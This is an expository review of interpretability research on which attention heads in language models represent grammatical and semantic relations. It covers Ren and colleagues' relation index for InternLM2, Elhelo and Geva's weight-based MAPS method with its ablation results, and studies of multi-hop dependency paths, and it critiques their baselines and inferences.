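1. Check that the head attends to "chased" more than to any other token, and that this weight is more than 2.2 times the second-largest. Otherwise, skip the head.
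2. Multiply a vector by the head's OV circuit and then by the unembedding matrix, and apply a softmax. This gives a probability for each of the 92,544 tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Keep only the probabilities of tokens that have already appeared in the text, counting repeated tokens once. Subtract their mean from each of them, and replace negative results with zero.
4. Divide the result for "cat" by the sum of the results for all these tokens.

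In symbols, if p(t) is the probability of token t and p̄ is the mean over the tokens so far:

q(t) = max(0, p(t) − p̄)

relation index = q(dependent) / Σₜ q(t)

Suppose four different tokens have appeared, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean is 0.25. Subtracting it and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.15 for the first token, 0.05 for the second and zero for the others. Dividing by their sum, 0.20, gives an index of 0.75 if the first token is the dependent and 0.25 if the second one is. Ren and colleagues average the index over positions and triplets to get one value for each head and relation.

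Steps 3 and 4 adapt a copying score from *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) by putting the dependent in the numerator instead of the most-attended token. This change is sensible because a head that just copies "chased" raises the probability of "chased", which increases the sum and lowers the index for "cat".

However, the index measures only the dependent's share of the increase, not the size of the increase. Probabilities of 0.2515, 0.2505, 0.2495 and 0.2485 also give the first token an index of 0.75, and so do 0.0004, 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001. A head that barely distinguishes the earlier tokens, or that mostly promotes words from outside the text, can therefore score as well as one that strongly promotes "cat".

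The attention test is relative too. For example, a head passes if it gives "chased" 11% of its attention and every other token at most 4%, but fails if it gives "chased" 45% and "dog" 30%. Ren and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.2 because larger ratios occurred less than 5% of the time. They found similar heads with thresholds of 2.0 and 2.5, so the results don't seem to depend on the exact number.

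The skipping in step 1 is more of a problem. The preprint by Ren and colleagues specifies that they average only over positions where the head attends to the governor, so the index doesn't reflect how often it does. A head that attends to verbs in one sentence in a thousand, and happens to promote the object in that sentence, gets a high index for objects. Neither version of the paper reports how many positions each average is based on.

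### Which vector goes through the OV circuit?

When a head at "room" attends to "chased", most of what it writes is the vector of "chased" multiplied by the OV circuit. But the formula in the published paper uses the vector of the current token, "room", so it gives what the head would write if it attended entirely to "room". The preprint has the same formula, so this is not a misprint in one version.

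The formula could still contain a slip in the notation. The copying score uses the head's actual output, in which each token contributes according to its attention weight, and Ren and colleagues may have done the same in their code. They describe the OV circuit as computing a head's output "at the current token regardless of the attention pattern", which fits the formula as printed but doesn't settle whether the notation is wrong.

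The choice matters because InternLM2 processes text from left to right, so the vector of "chased" can't record which object will follow. A high index for objects would therefore mean something different for each vector:

- If it is the vector of "chased", the head can only promote words that are likely objects of "chased" in general, or likely in view of the preceding words. It can't be retrieving the object of this particular sentence.
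- If it is the vector of the current token, "room", that vector may well contain information about "cat", because "room" comes later. But then the head isn't recalling "cat" by attending to "chased".
- If it is the head's actual output, "cat" may contribute to it directly, because the head can attend to "cat" as well.

In the last case, even a head that only copies can get a fairly high index. Suppose it attends mostly to "chased" and somewhat to "cat", and its output gives "chased" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.3, and three other earlier tokens a combined 0.2. Subtracting the mean of 0.2 leaves 0.3 for "chased" and 0.1 for "cat", so the index for "cat" is 0.25. Such a head might still track objects through its QK circuit, by attending to a verb and its object together, but its OV circuit would contain no information about objects.

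Subjects don't have this problem. "Dog" comes before "chased", so the vector for "chased" can record that its subject is "dog", and a later head can read this from that vector.

### Subjects, objects and modifiers

The highest indexes were close to 0.3 for subjects and objects, and slightly lower for modifiers. (In the preprint, the figure for subjects and objects is 0.4.) About ten heads stood out for objects, while high values for subjects were spread over more heads. Ren and colleagues suggested that the model may store the object relation in a few heads and the subject relation in many.

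An index of 0.3 is well above chance. The indexes of all the tokens so far add up to 1, so in a sentence with 20 different tokens the average is 0.05. As a baseline, Ren and colleagues replaced the dependent in every triplet with the tenth token of the text, and every head's index fell below 0.1.

This baseline rules out few other explanations. The tenth token could be a comma or "the", while an object is nearly always a noun or pronoun and usually comes shortly after its verb. A head that promoted nouns in general, or any word soon after the one it attends to, would easily do better on objects than on tenth tokens. The original copying score avoids part of this problem by using sequences of random tokens, where a head's usual preferences for certain words should average out, unlike in real sentences. A fairer baseline would replace "cat" with another noun from the same sentence, at a similar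 distance from the verb.

Objects gave results at least as clear as subjects did, which is also a little surprising. A head can read the subject from the verb's vector but can only predict the object, so one might expect clearer results for subjects if the heads worked as described. Perhaps the heads promote typical objects of each verb, which would be a real association between words, or perhaps the index reflects one of the other effects above.

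It is also unclear why a head would promote the dependent at these positions. For this test, Ren and colleagues split the passages into single sentences and considered only positions from the second word of the triplet onwards. After "The dog chased the cat from the", the next word is "room", so promoting "cat" would make the prediction worse. The pen example is different because the text returns to the pen in a second sentence. In single sentences, a head with a high index is probably not predicting the next word. It may instead be carrying information about "cat" for later layers to use, and multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix would then give "cat" a high score. That would be an interesting finding about grammar, but a different one from what Ren and colleagues describe.

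### Seven relations between letters

The entities in AGENDA often consist of several tokens, which the index can't easily handle. Ren and colleagues therefore replaced each entity with a capital letter, turning "We present a CRF model for Event Detection" into "We present a B for C". They also removed the most frequent function words to reduce noise.

The highest indexes were about 0.4 for Part-of and Used-for, 0.6 for Feature-of and 1.0 for Hyponym-of, mostly larger than those for the dependencies. Ren and colleagues considered the patterns clearer than those for grammar, and counted 5 to 15 heads for each relation.

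Some of this increase probably comes from the editing, because removing words leaves fewer tokens to share the index. If "We present a B for C" is cut to "present B C", the average index rises from a sixth to a third. An average of exactly 1.0 requires the right letter to be the only token above the mean in every case that counted, which is much more likely if the head passed the attention test only a few times.

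A head that raised all capital letters equally would also do very well. In a sentence with two letters, it would get 0.5 for any relation between them, in either direction. Ren and colleagues reversed the triplets and found that some heads had high indexes in both directions, which they interpreted as the model understanding that the relations are reciprocal. A preference for capital letters would produce the same result. Conjunction provides a rough check, since "B and C" means the same as "C and B" and one might expect similar results in both directions. The highest index for conjunction was a little over 0.3 in one direction and about 0.6 in the other. Either the order of the letters affects the heads, or there were too few examples for the highest value to mean much.

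Replacing the entities with letters also removes the meaning that would make these relations semantic. A model might have learned that a CRF model is useful for event detection, but it can't have learned this about B and C. Only the surrounding words could reveal the relation, and Ren and colleagues removed the kind of words that would help most, such as "for" and "and". The vector of B can't encode that C comes next either, so a head could predict C only from the order of the alphabet. If Ren and colleagues assigned the letters alphabetically, as their example suggests, a head that promotes the next letter would score well on every relation whose second entity directly follows the first. These results therefore can't show whether heads represent knowledge such as the fact that a wheel is part of a car.

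### One winner for each triplet

The claim of a many-to-many mapping comes from a separate count. Ren and colleagues reasoned that relations depend on context, so different sentences may use different heads. For each triplet, they averaged each head's index over the relevant positions and ranked the heads by that average. They then counted how many times each head ranked first. For each relation, around 5 to 15 heads frequently ranked first, and head 4 in layer 2 often did so for the dependencies. Ren and colleagues wrote that this "may indicate" that human-defined relations are "not mutually exclusive from the LLMs' point of view". In the next sentence, they state without qualification that a many-to-many mapping exists.

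The first half of the mapping is that one relation involves several heads. Each triplet has exactly one winner by construction, so the count can only show this if the winner varies from one triplet to the next. Here are invented indexes for two models with two heads each:

| | Model 1, head A | Model 1, head B | Model 2, head A | Model 2, head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first object | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
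| second object | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.60 |
| third object | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| fourth object | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.60 |
| triplets won | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In model 1, both heads represent every object, and tiny differences decide which one wins. In model 2, each head represents only a different half of the objects. The number of wins is the same in both models, and the average index is about 0.3 for every head. But model 1 has a single relation with a backup head, while model 2 may have split "object" into two categories of its own, as BERT seems to do with near and distant adjectives. Reporting the runners-up for each triplet would have distinguished the two models.

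Choosing the highest of up to 384 averages also favours unreliable ones. A head that attends to the governor at only one position, and happens to promote the dependent there, can get an index near 1 for that triplet and be chosen over a head that averages 0.5 across ten positions. Some of the variety among the chosen heads is therefore probably noise.

The number of wins varies widely between relations. The most successful head for objects won more than 600 triplets, and the one for subjects won more than 200. The highest count was about 60 for Used-for, under 10 for Part-of and Hyponym-of, and about four for Feature-of. Ren and colleagues don't define "frequently", but for Feature-of it can't mean more than about four wins. The evidence that several heads recur across sentences is reasonable for the dependencies and very weak for most of the semantic relations.

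The second half of the mapping is that one head is involved in several relations. A head could also win for many relations because it is active in general. For example, if head 4 in layer 2 often attends sharply to one content word and promotes others nearby, it will win many triplets of every kind. There is evidence that some heads matter for all sorts of purposes. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* ranked the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a much larger model, by their importance for 14 tasks, and the rankings correlated positively for every pair of tasks. Even for two tasks with a correlation of only 0.13, a reading comprehension test and a test of cause and effect, 71% of the most important heads were the same. (The researchers counted the top 30% of heads, so chance alone would give 30%.)

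Ren and colleagues could have tested this explanation by repeating the count with unrelated pairs of words, such as the triplets with the tenth token that they had already used as a baseline, but they don't report such a count. If head 4 in layer 2 ranked first for those pairs too, its success would have nothing to do with grammatical relations. More than twenty layers follow this head, so reading its output directly as vocabulary is also a particularly uncertain guide to its effect on the model's predictions.

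Ren and colleagues did not ablate any of the heads, so we also don't know whether the model needs any of them to handle subjects or objects. Even if the sharing is real, the count doesn't show whether the categories overlap or the head is polysemantic.

### In-context learning and later tests

The study mainly aimed to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Ren and colleagues trained a similar model with 20 layers from scratch and tested it during training. The model began to answer in the same format as the examples after about 400 steps (1.6 billion tokens), but it began to give correct answers on tasks such as telling (fruit, month) pairs from (month, fruit) pairs only after at least 1,000 steps (about 4 billion tokens). The relation index of some heads started to rise at around the same time, and Ren and colleagues inferred that these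 heads play a crucial role in in-context learning.

This is weak evidence, because many things improve in the first few thousand steps of training. Ren and colleagues also plotted only a sample of heads whose index was rising, and dropped the 2.2 threshold because few heads passed it early in training. The plotted indexes reached about 0.16 for subjects but only about 0.1 for objects and modifiers, which is roughly the upper limit of the baseline in InternLM2-1.8B. Olsson and colleagues had made a similar argument from timing about ordinary induction heads, but more cautiously, describing their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

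In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later tested the role of ordinary induction heads by ablating them in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. InternLM2-20B is a larger relative of the model that Ren and colleagues studied, with 48 layers of 48 heads. Crosbie and Shutova used Ren and colleagues' mathematical description of heads, but chose which heads to ablate by prefix matching instead of the relation index. In one task, the model had to recognise letter sequences with a repeating pattern, such as "X H X H". With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Ablating the 1% of heads with the strongest prefix matching reduced its accuracy to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%.

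Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the damage came from losing this pattern of attention. A researcher could test relation heads the same way, by blocking only a head's attention to governors and checking whether the model gets worse at the relation.

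In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts for the same task, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. They took the top 2% of heads of each type in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, but the two types' scores were still correlated, and function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

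At first, ablating induction heads seemed to harm in-context learning. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the heads that were also among the top function vector heads, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads still did a lot of harm when the researchers spared the top induction heads. Induction heads in those models therefore seemed important mostly because some of them were also function vector heads. Heads with a high relation index could be misleading in the same way, since nobody has checked which other types of head they overlap with.

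Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads and lose that behaviour later in training. Ren and colleagues found that the copying scores of some heads in their model began to fall after about 1,000 steps, just as the model began to give correct answers. They speculated that copying sometimes gets in the way of the right answer. The scores may have fallen because some of these heads were turning into function vector heads, although the two studies measured copying and induction differently.

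No published test seems to have applied the relation index to a larger model. Later work on relations has used other methods, and some of it suggests that a single head may not do everything the index measures. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes circuits in which different heads perform different steps. In "Donna has apple", a "local syntactic head" attends from "apple" to "Donna", which links the object to the subject. A separate "predicting head" produces an answer such as "vehicle" from "car". The relation index requires one head to attend to the first word and promote the second, so a head that only links the words could have a low index and still be essential to the relation.

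## Six models: finding relations in the weights of the heads

Ren and colleagues' relation index depended on particular sentences, and small choices about those sentences could change the result. Elhelo and Geva (2025), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoided this problem with MAPS, a method that uses a model's weights, without any input text, to work out what each head would write for any token it might attend to. MAPS then scores every head for relations such as country-to-capital. They applied it to 20 relations and six models and found that, for most relations, heads ranged continuously from strong to weak, with no small, separate group at the top. Ablating the highest-scoring heads often destroyed a model's ability to use the relation, but in the Llama models it sometimes did no harm.

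### From weights to a table of word pairs

Suppose a head attends only to the token "France". The model starts with a fixed vector for each token, which is a row of its embedding matrix E. The head multiplies the vector for "France" by its OV circuit, and the unembedding matrix U turns the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

m(France) = e(France) W_V W_O U

Repeating this for every token gives one big table for the head:

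M = E W_V W_O U

Each row of M corresponds to a token the head might attend to, and each column to a token it might promote. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so M contains about 2.5 billion scores for each head. Elhage and colleagues had already described this table, and *Successor Heads* (2023) used a version of it for one relation. Elhelo and Geva turned it into a general method.

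The formula assumes that the vector for "France" still resembles its starting vector when the head reads it. That becomes less true in later layers, because each layer adds to the vector. To correct for some of this, Elhelo and Geva first pass the starting vectors through the model's first MLP layer. (They skip this step for Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it.)

To score a head for a relation R, they collect a set D of word pairs (s, t), such as (France, Paris). They then count how often the head ranks t among its top k tokens when it attends to s:

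φ_R(M) = (1/|D|) Σ 1[t ∈ topₖ(m(s))]

The sum runs over all pairs in D, and 1[…] is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. For most relations, k is 10, or 25 for the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. For copying, where the head promotes the same token it attends to, k is 1, or 3 for Llama.

Here are invented results for one head and four countries, with k = 10:

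| Token attended to | Capital | Rank of the capital in that row | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 | yes |
| Egypt | Cairo | 6 | yes |
| Chile | Santiago | 14 | no |
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 3,200 | no |

Two of the four capitals are in the top ten, so the relation score is 0.5. Elhelo and Geva say a head implements a relation if its score is at least 0.15, so this head qualifies. Santiago, which just misses the top ten, counts the same as Sofia, which the head doesn't promote at all.

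### How much does a score of 15% mean?

The 15% threshold is lenient. With the 32 country-capital pairs used for the Pythia models, a head needs only five correct capitals to qualify.

To check whether heads could reach 15% by chance, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV circuits with random matrices that had the same average and spread as the real ones in each layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices qualified for some relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads. No random matrices qualified in the other five models.

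This rules out chance, but a head could also qualify without linking any country to its own capital. If it promoted the same ten capitals whichever country it attended to, it would score 10/32, or 31%. The problem is worse for the noun-to-pronoun relation, whose targets are a few words such as "she", "he", "it" and "they". A head that promoted pronouns after every token would score nearly 100%. A better check would shuffle the pairs, giving (France, Cairo) and (Egypt, Paris). A head with a fixed list of capitals would score just as well on the shuffled pairs, but one that tracked the relation would score lower. Elhelo and Geva don't report such a check. For relations with many different targets, the problem affects only weaker heads, because a fixed list of ten tokens can't cover 32 capitals. The best country-to-capital head in Pythia 12B scored 0.97, or 31 of the 32.

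### Associations between words, not links within a sentence

All the relations in the study link a word to an associated word:

| Category | Relations tested |
|---|---|
| algorithmic | copying (say → say), copying names (Walt → Walt), first letter (bend → b), last letter (bend → d), following year (1728 → 1729) |
| knowledge | capital (Chile → Santiago), language (Denmark → Danish), broader class (tiger → animal), company (Xbox → Microsoft), workplace (chef → kitchen) |
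| linguistic | comparative (big → bigger), superlative (high → highest), pronoun (Anna → she), past tense (eat → ate), antonym (love → hate), synonym (ill → sick), homophone (steal → steel), compound (hot → hotdog) |
| translation | French (cat → chat), Spanish (cat → gato) |

Even the linguistic relations here are very different from subjects and objects, which link two words in a particular sentence. The row for "chased" in M is the same for every sentence, so it could at best list typical objects. MAPS therefore can't identify heads for grammatical dependencies, and its results don't directly confirm or contradict the BERT results.

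M also leaves out the QK circuit. A high score means a head would promote "Paris" if it attended to "France", but the head might rarely attend to countries.

### Comparing the weights with behaviour

The six models were GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. To test whether the scores predict what heads do in practice, Elhelo and Geva gave the models short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They multiplied each head's output at the last word by the unembedding matrix and checked whether "London" was among the top tokens. This gave each head a second relation score, based on its behaviour, and they calculated how well the two scores correlated across all the heads in a model.

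They did this twice, first forcing each head to attend only to the last word and then letting it attend normally. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

| Relation | Correlation, last word only | Correlation, normal attention | Highest score of any head |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying names | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
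| compound | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The high correlations in the first column are less impressive than they look. If a head attends only to "England", its output is the vector for "England" multiplied by the same OV circuit used to compute M. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether that vector still resembles its starting vector, which it usually does.

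The second column reports a test of behaviour. Most correlations remain high, but the one for last letters falls from 0.67 to 0.36. Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads switch to another operation depending on the context. Last letters are also hard to measure because only two heads in this model reach the threshold for them.

A lack of suitable heads can't explain every drop. In Pythia 12B, the correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.57 even though 23 heads qualify for copying names. Heads probably often attend to something else, and so don't do what their weights would allow. One head in GPT-2 small has a score of 0.88 for copying names according to its weights. Its measured score was only 0.23 with the prompt "This is a document about" and a name, but rose to 0.92 when the prompt contained examples of names being copied.

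Because MAPS doesn't depend on a prompt, it can find heads that are inactive in a particular experiment. In GPT-2 small, it identified all three main heads that copy the right name in sentences about Mary and John, along with six of the backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the main ones.

M covers only single-token words, but the scores also predicted behaviour for multi-token words. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation for these words was at most 0.05 lower than for single-token words.

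### Removing the heads

Elhelo and Geva then tested whether the models need these heads. For each relation, they wrote a prompt that requires it, such as "The capital of France is", and removed heads in order of their relation score by setting their outputs to zero. They stopped when accuracy reached zero, no heads with a score above zero remained, or they had removed 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B).

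They made two comparisons. One was to remove the same number of random heads. The other was to remove the relation heads and test the model on control tasks, which use other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
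| language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.63 |
| pronoun | 105 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |

The model named nearly every capital before the ablation and none after it, while doing just as well as before on the control tasks. This is much stronger causal evidence than any of the studies of InternLM2 or BERT's individual relations provided.

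The result for comparatives is less clear. Removing 150 heads reduced accuracy from 0.91 to 0.20, but it also reduced accuracy on the control tasks from 0.92 to 0.63, so at least some of these heads must do something more general. The prompt for comparatives, like most of the others, was a list of examples ("lovely-> lovelier; edgy-> edgier"), so some of the heads may help the model continue any pattern of this kind.

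Both comparisons also have weaknesses. The random heads could come from any layer, while the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, so part of the difference might be due to depth. Elhelo and Geva allowed a control task only if fewer than 15% of the target relation's heads also served the control relation. This rule is reasonable for checking that the model still works in general, but the unharmed control tasks can't show that relations have separate heads, because the relations that share the most heads with the target were never used as its controls. In GPT-2 XL, three of the ten relations in this test had no eligible control task, either because of shared heads or because the model's accuracy on the target and control tasks differed too much.

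### Is it a small set of heads?

Pythia 12B has 1,440 heads, so the 75 removed for capitals are about 5% of the total, and the 150 removed for comparatives are about 10%. Only 31 heads in this model reach the 15% threshold for capitals and 28 for comparatives, so most of the removed heads didn't qualify as relation heads. The published results give accuracy only after all the heads were removed, so it isn't clear how much removing just the 31 strongest heads for capitals would have lowered it.

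The number of heads needed might be much smaller than 75, because Elhelo and Geva ranked heads by how well they fit the relation, and removing some of them may have made no difference. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing just 19 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22 and did not harm performance on the control tasks.

Ranking heads by how much their removal hurts performance can give even smaller sets. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed many random subsets of heads from Llama and Qwen models and measured accuracy each time. They then estimated each head's effect with a regression that assumes only a few heads matter. Removing as few as five heads reduced performance on abilities such as arithmetic or writing code by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks. But when they kept the important heads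 for a task and removed most of the others, the model did poorly. So a small set of heads can be necessary for an ability without performing most of the computation behind it.

In the Llama models, the heads that MAPS identified weren't always necessary either. Elhelo and Geva removed all 35 heads in Llama-3.1 8B that scored above zero for pronouns, and accuracy stayed at 0.98. When they removed all 54 heads for Spanish translation, accuracy rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.97. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 133 heads for languages only reduced accuracy from 0.96 to 0.90.

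Other heads may have compensated for the removed ones, or the relation may depend mainly on MLP layers. The removal affected only the last position in the prompt, so if a head had already retrieved the Spanish word at the position of the English one, a later head could still copy it from there. Whatever the reason, a high relation score doesn't guarantee that the model depends on the head.

### Scores without a clear cut-off

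This is how many heads reached the 15% threshold for some of the relations, followed by the share of classified heads that serve relations from more than one of the four categories:

| Model | Capital | Copying names | Comparative | First letter | Synonym | Homophone | Heads in several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 60 | 71 | 45 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 17 | 25 | 47 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 29% |
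| Pythia 6.9B | 26 | 27 | 27 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 31 | 23 | 28 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26 | 14 | 25 | 19 | 2 | 2 | 11% |

These counts depend heavily on the threshold, because no obvious gap separates the heads that implement a relation from those that don't. Elhelo and Geva found that heads vary widely in how strongly they implement a relation. They concluded that a model can encode a single association in many components. Changing only a few of those components may therefore not be enough to edit the association.

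The evidence that one relation maps to many heads is therefore stronger for these relations than it was in InternLM2, where each triplet had only one top-scoring head. MAPS scores every head on every pair, so it also shows the many other heads that score highly.

These scores are averages, though, so a head that scores 0.3 might handle only European countries, or it might weakly favour the right capital for every country but usually rank it just outside the top ten. Publishing the scores for individual countries would show which.

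Several partial heads may also carry out one operation together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer model into simple parts without regard to the boundaries between heads. The parts they found in attention layers typically spanned several heads. Nobody has applied their method to country-to-capital heads in the models above, but their finding could explain why a relation might have dozens of partial heads and no complete one.

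### Starting from the head instead of the relation

A list of 20 relations can't include an operation that nobody thought to put on it. Elhelo and Geva therefore also worked in the opposite direction, and asked what each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B does most strongly:

1. For each token, compare the length of its vector before and after the OV circuit, and keep the 30 tokens whose vectors grow the most (or shrink the least).
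2. For each of these tokens, list the five tokens that the head promotes most.
3. Ask GPT-4o, a large language model, to describe any pattern in the lists.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads. Five graduate students checked 272 heads and found that in 80% of cases GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. Most of its mistakes were descriptions of patterns that the students couldn't see, so 62% is probably an overestimate.

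Some of the patterns resemble familiar relations but don't match them exactly. One head in Pythia 6.9B links a period of time to a longer one, such as "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another links historical names and objects to dates, such as "Napoleon" to 1800, "Confederate" to 1863 and "lantern" to 1870. A third completes cut-off words, such as "inhib" to "inhibition", but it also links "prophyl" (as in "prophylactic") to "protection", and most of its strongest examples relate to protecting or resisting.

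These heads are easy to describe in ordinary language, but a researcher starting from a standard list of relations would be unlikely to test for "object to the period it reminds people of". The third head fits such a list especially badly, because completing words and promoting words about protection would normally count as two different relations. These examples support the view that a head can have its own coherent category that cuts across the human ones. But the examples were selected, and each shows only the tokens on which the head acts most strongly.

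### Does sharing increase with model size?

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of research on ablating heads, states that the problem of polysemantic heads "appears to increase with model scale" because larger models pack more functions into each head. If so, results from small models would underestimate how much relations share heads in larger ones. But the review gives no source or data for this claim. The closest evidence it cites is a study of one head in a four-layer model, which can't show a trend across model sizes, and a study of how neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. Kadem and Zheng also acknowledge that ablation studies often focus on small models such as BERT and GPT-2.

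In the MAPS figures, by contrast, the share of classified heads that serve several categories falls from 38% in GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the six models, to 11% in Llama-3.1 70B, the largest. Elhelo and Geva describe a general decrease with size, with the exception of Llama-3.1 8B, whose share is also 11%.

However, the share doesn't fall with size within either family of models, staying at 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models, even though the larger Llama has almost nine times as many parameters. All of the decline is between families, which also differ in training data, vocabulary and architecture. The tests differed too. For example, the Llama models were not tested on the relation between a year and the following year, which had 47 heads in GPT-2 XL, because too few years are single tokens in the Llama vocabulary.

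Unlike the other models, Llama-3.1 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same W_K and W_V but have their own W_Q and W_O. Each group contains four heads in the 8B model and eight in the 70B model. When heads in a group attend to the same token, they read the same information from it and differ only in how they write it. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in a group often implement the same relation, or that one promotes a word while another suppresses it. This makes the number of heads per relation harder to interpret, since four country-to-capital heads in one group might be better described as one read step with four write steps. They suggest that grouping may also explain the low share of multi-category heads in Llama-3.1 8B, but they don't say how.

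GPT-2 XL shares heads between relations nearly twice as much as Pythia 6.9B, even though it has more heads (1,200 versus 1,024), so a shortage of heads doesn't explain the pattern well. However, the heads in Pythia 6.9B are twice as wide, so the size of each head might matter more than the number.

The share of multi-category heads also underestimates sharing in every model. A head that promotes both capitals and languages counts as serving only one category, because both relations are in the knowledge category. The measure also omits operations outside the list. If larger models have learned more operations that nobody tested, their heads could serve more functions than those of small models and still look more specialised.

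Other studies partly support the idea that heads become more specialised in larger models. Bair and colleagues found that the sets of heads that different abilities depend on tend to be more distinct in larger models, although some heads remain important for many tasks. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that heads which help to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words were less sensitive to changes in position and part of speech in Pythia's 410-million-parameter model than in its 14-million-parameter one. The heads in the smaller model may have had simpler functions that happened to help with this task.

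In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then ask for the fact. In GPT-2 small, the heads that most influenced whether the model copied the falsehood or gave the true answer were influential for every category of question. In Pythia 6.9B, many influential heads mattered for some categories and hardly at all for others. Campregher and colleagues interpreted this as specialisation that grows with model size, but said that confirming it would require testing several sizes of the same model family.

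These heads may not all be specialised. One head in layer 24 of Pythia 6.9B promoted the falsehood when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its behaviour depends on the category, but a head that does opposite things for different inputs could just as well be polysemantic. Its average effect over all the prompts was close to zero, so ranking heads by average effect would have missed it.

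## Llama 3, Qwen3 and GPT-2 XL: single dependencies and longer paths

MAPS can't find heads for subjects, objects or other dependencies, because these relations only exist within a sentence. To look for them in larger models, researchers must still measure where heads attend in annotated text. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, with BERT-large for comparison. They asked whether heads follow the single links that UD defines, or chains of two or three links. In the three newer models, the best head for a chain was always more accurate than the best head for the chain's first link. Disabling the heads that matched a chain also usually did more damage. But words at the ends of a chain tend to be closer together, which may explain much of both results.

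### Chains of dependencies

In "He sat on the chair", UD links "sat" to "chair" as an oblique modifier (obl) and "chair" to "on" as a case marker (case). "Sat" and "on" are therefore connected only through "chair", by a path of two steps. Sashida and colleagues call this path obl+case and score heads on it as if it were a single relation.

To find such chains, they took all the single links in the training part of the English Web Treebank, a UD-annotated corpus, and joined each link to the ones that continue it. They kept every type of chain that occurred at least 50 times and then tried to extend it by another link. They chose nine two-link chains to study closely, each of which includes more than half of the examples of its first link. For example, there are 9,095 obl+case chains for 9,150 oblique modifiers, because nearly all of these modifiers come with a preposition.

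Linguists don't usually treat these chains as units, but for prepositions, whether a path is a chain depends on the annotation scheme. SUD, a rival to UD that gives function words more prominence, attaches "on" directly to "sat", so UD's two-link path obl+case is a single link in SUD. A head that attends from "on" to "sat" may therefore match a human-defined relation in SUD rather than have a category of its own.

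### A score for models that only look back

As in the BERT studies, the word a head attends to most is its prediction, and a relation's score is the accuracy of its best head. But in these models, only the later word of a pair can attend to the earlier one, so Sashida and colleagues ignore which word is the governor.

For the link between "sat" and "chair", a head has to attend from "chair" back to "sat". For the chain, it has to attend from "on" back to "sat". These are the scores for the three relations in the example:

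| Model | sat–on (obl+case) | sat–chair (obl) | chair–on (case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.1% | 40.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 31.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 26.6% | 48.6% |
| BERT-large | 68.8% | 31.3% | 89.3% |

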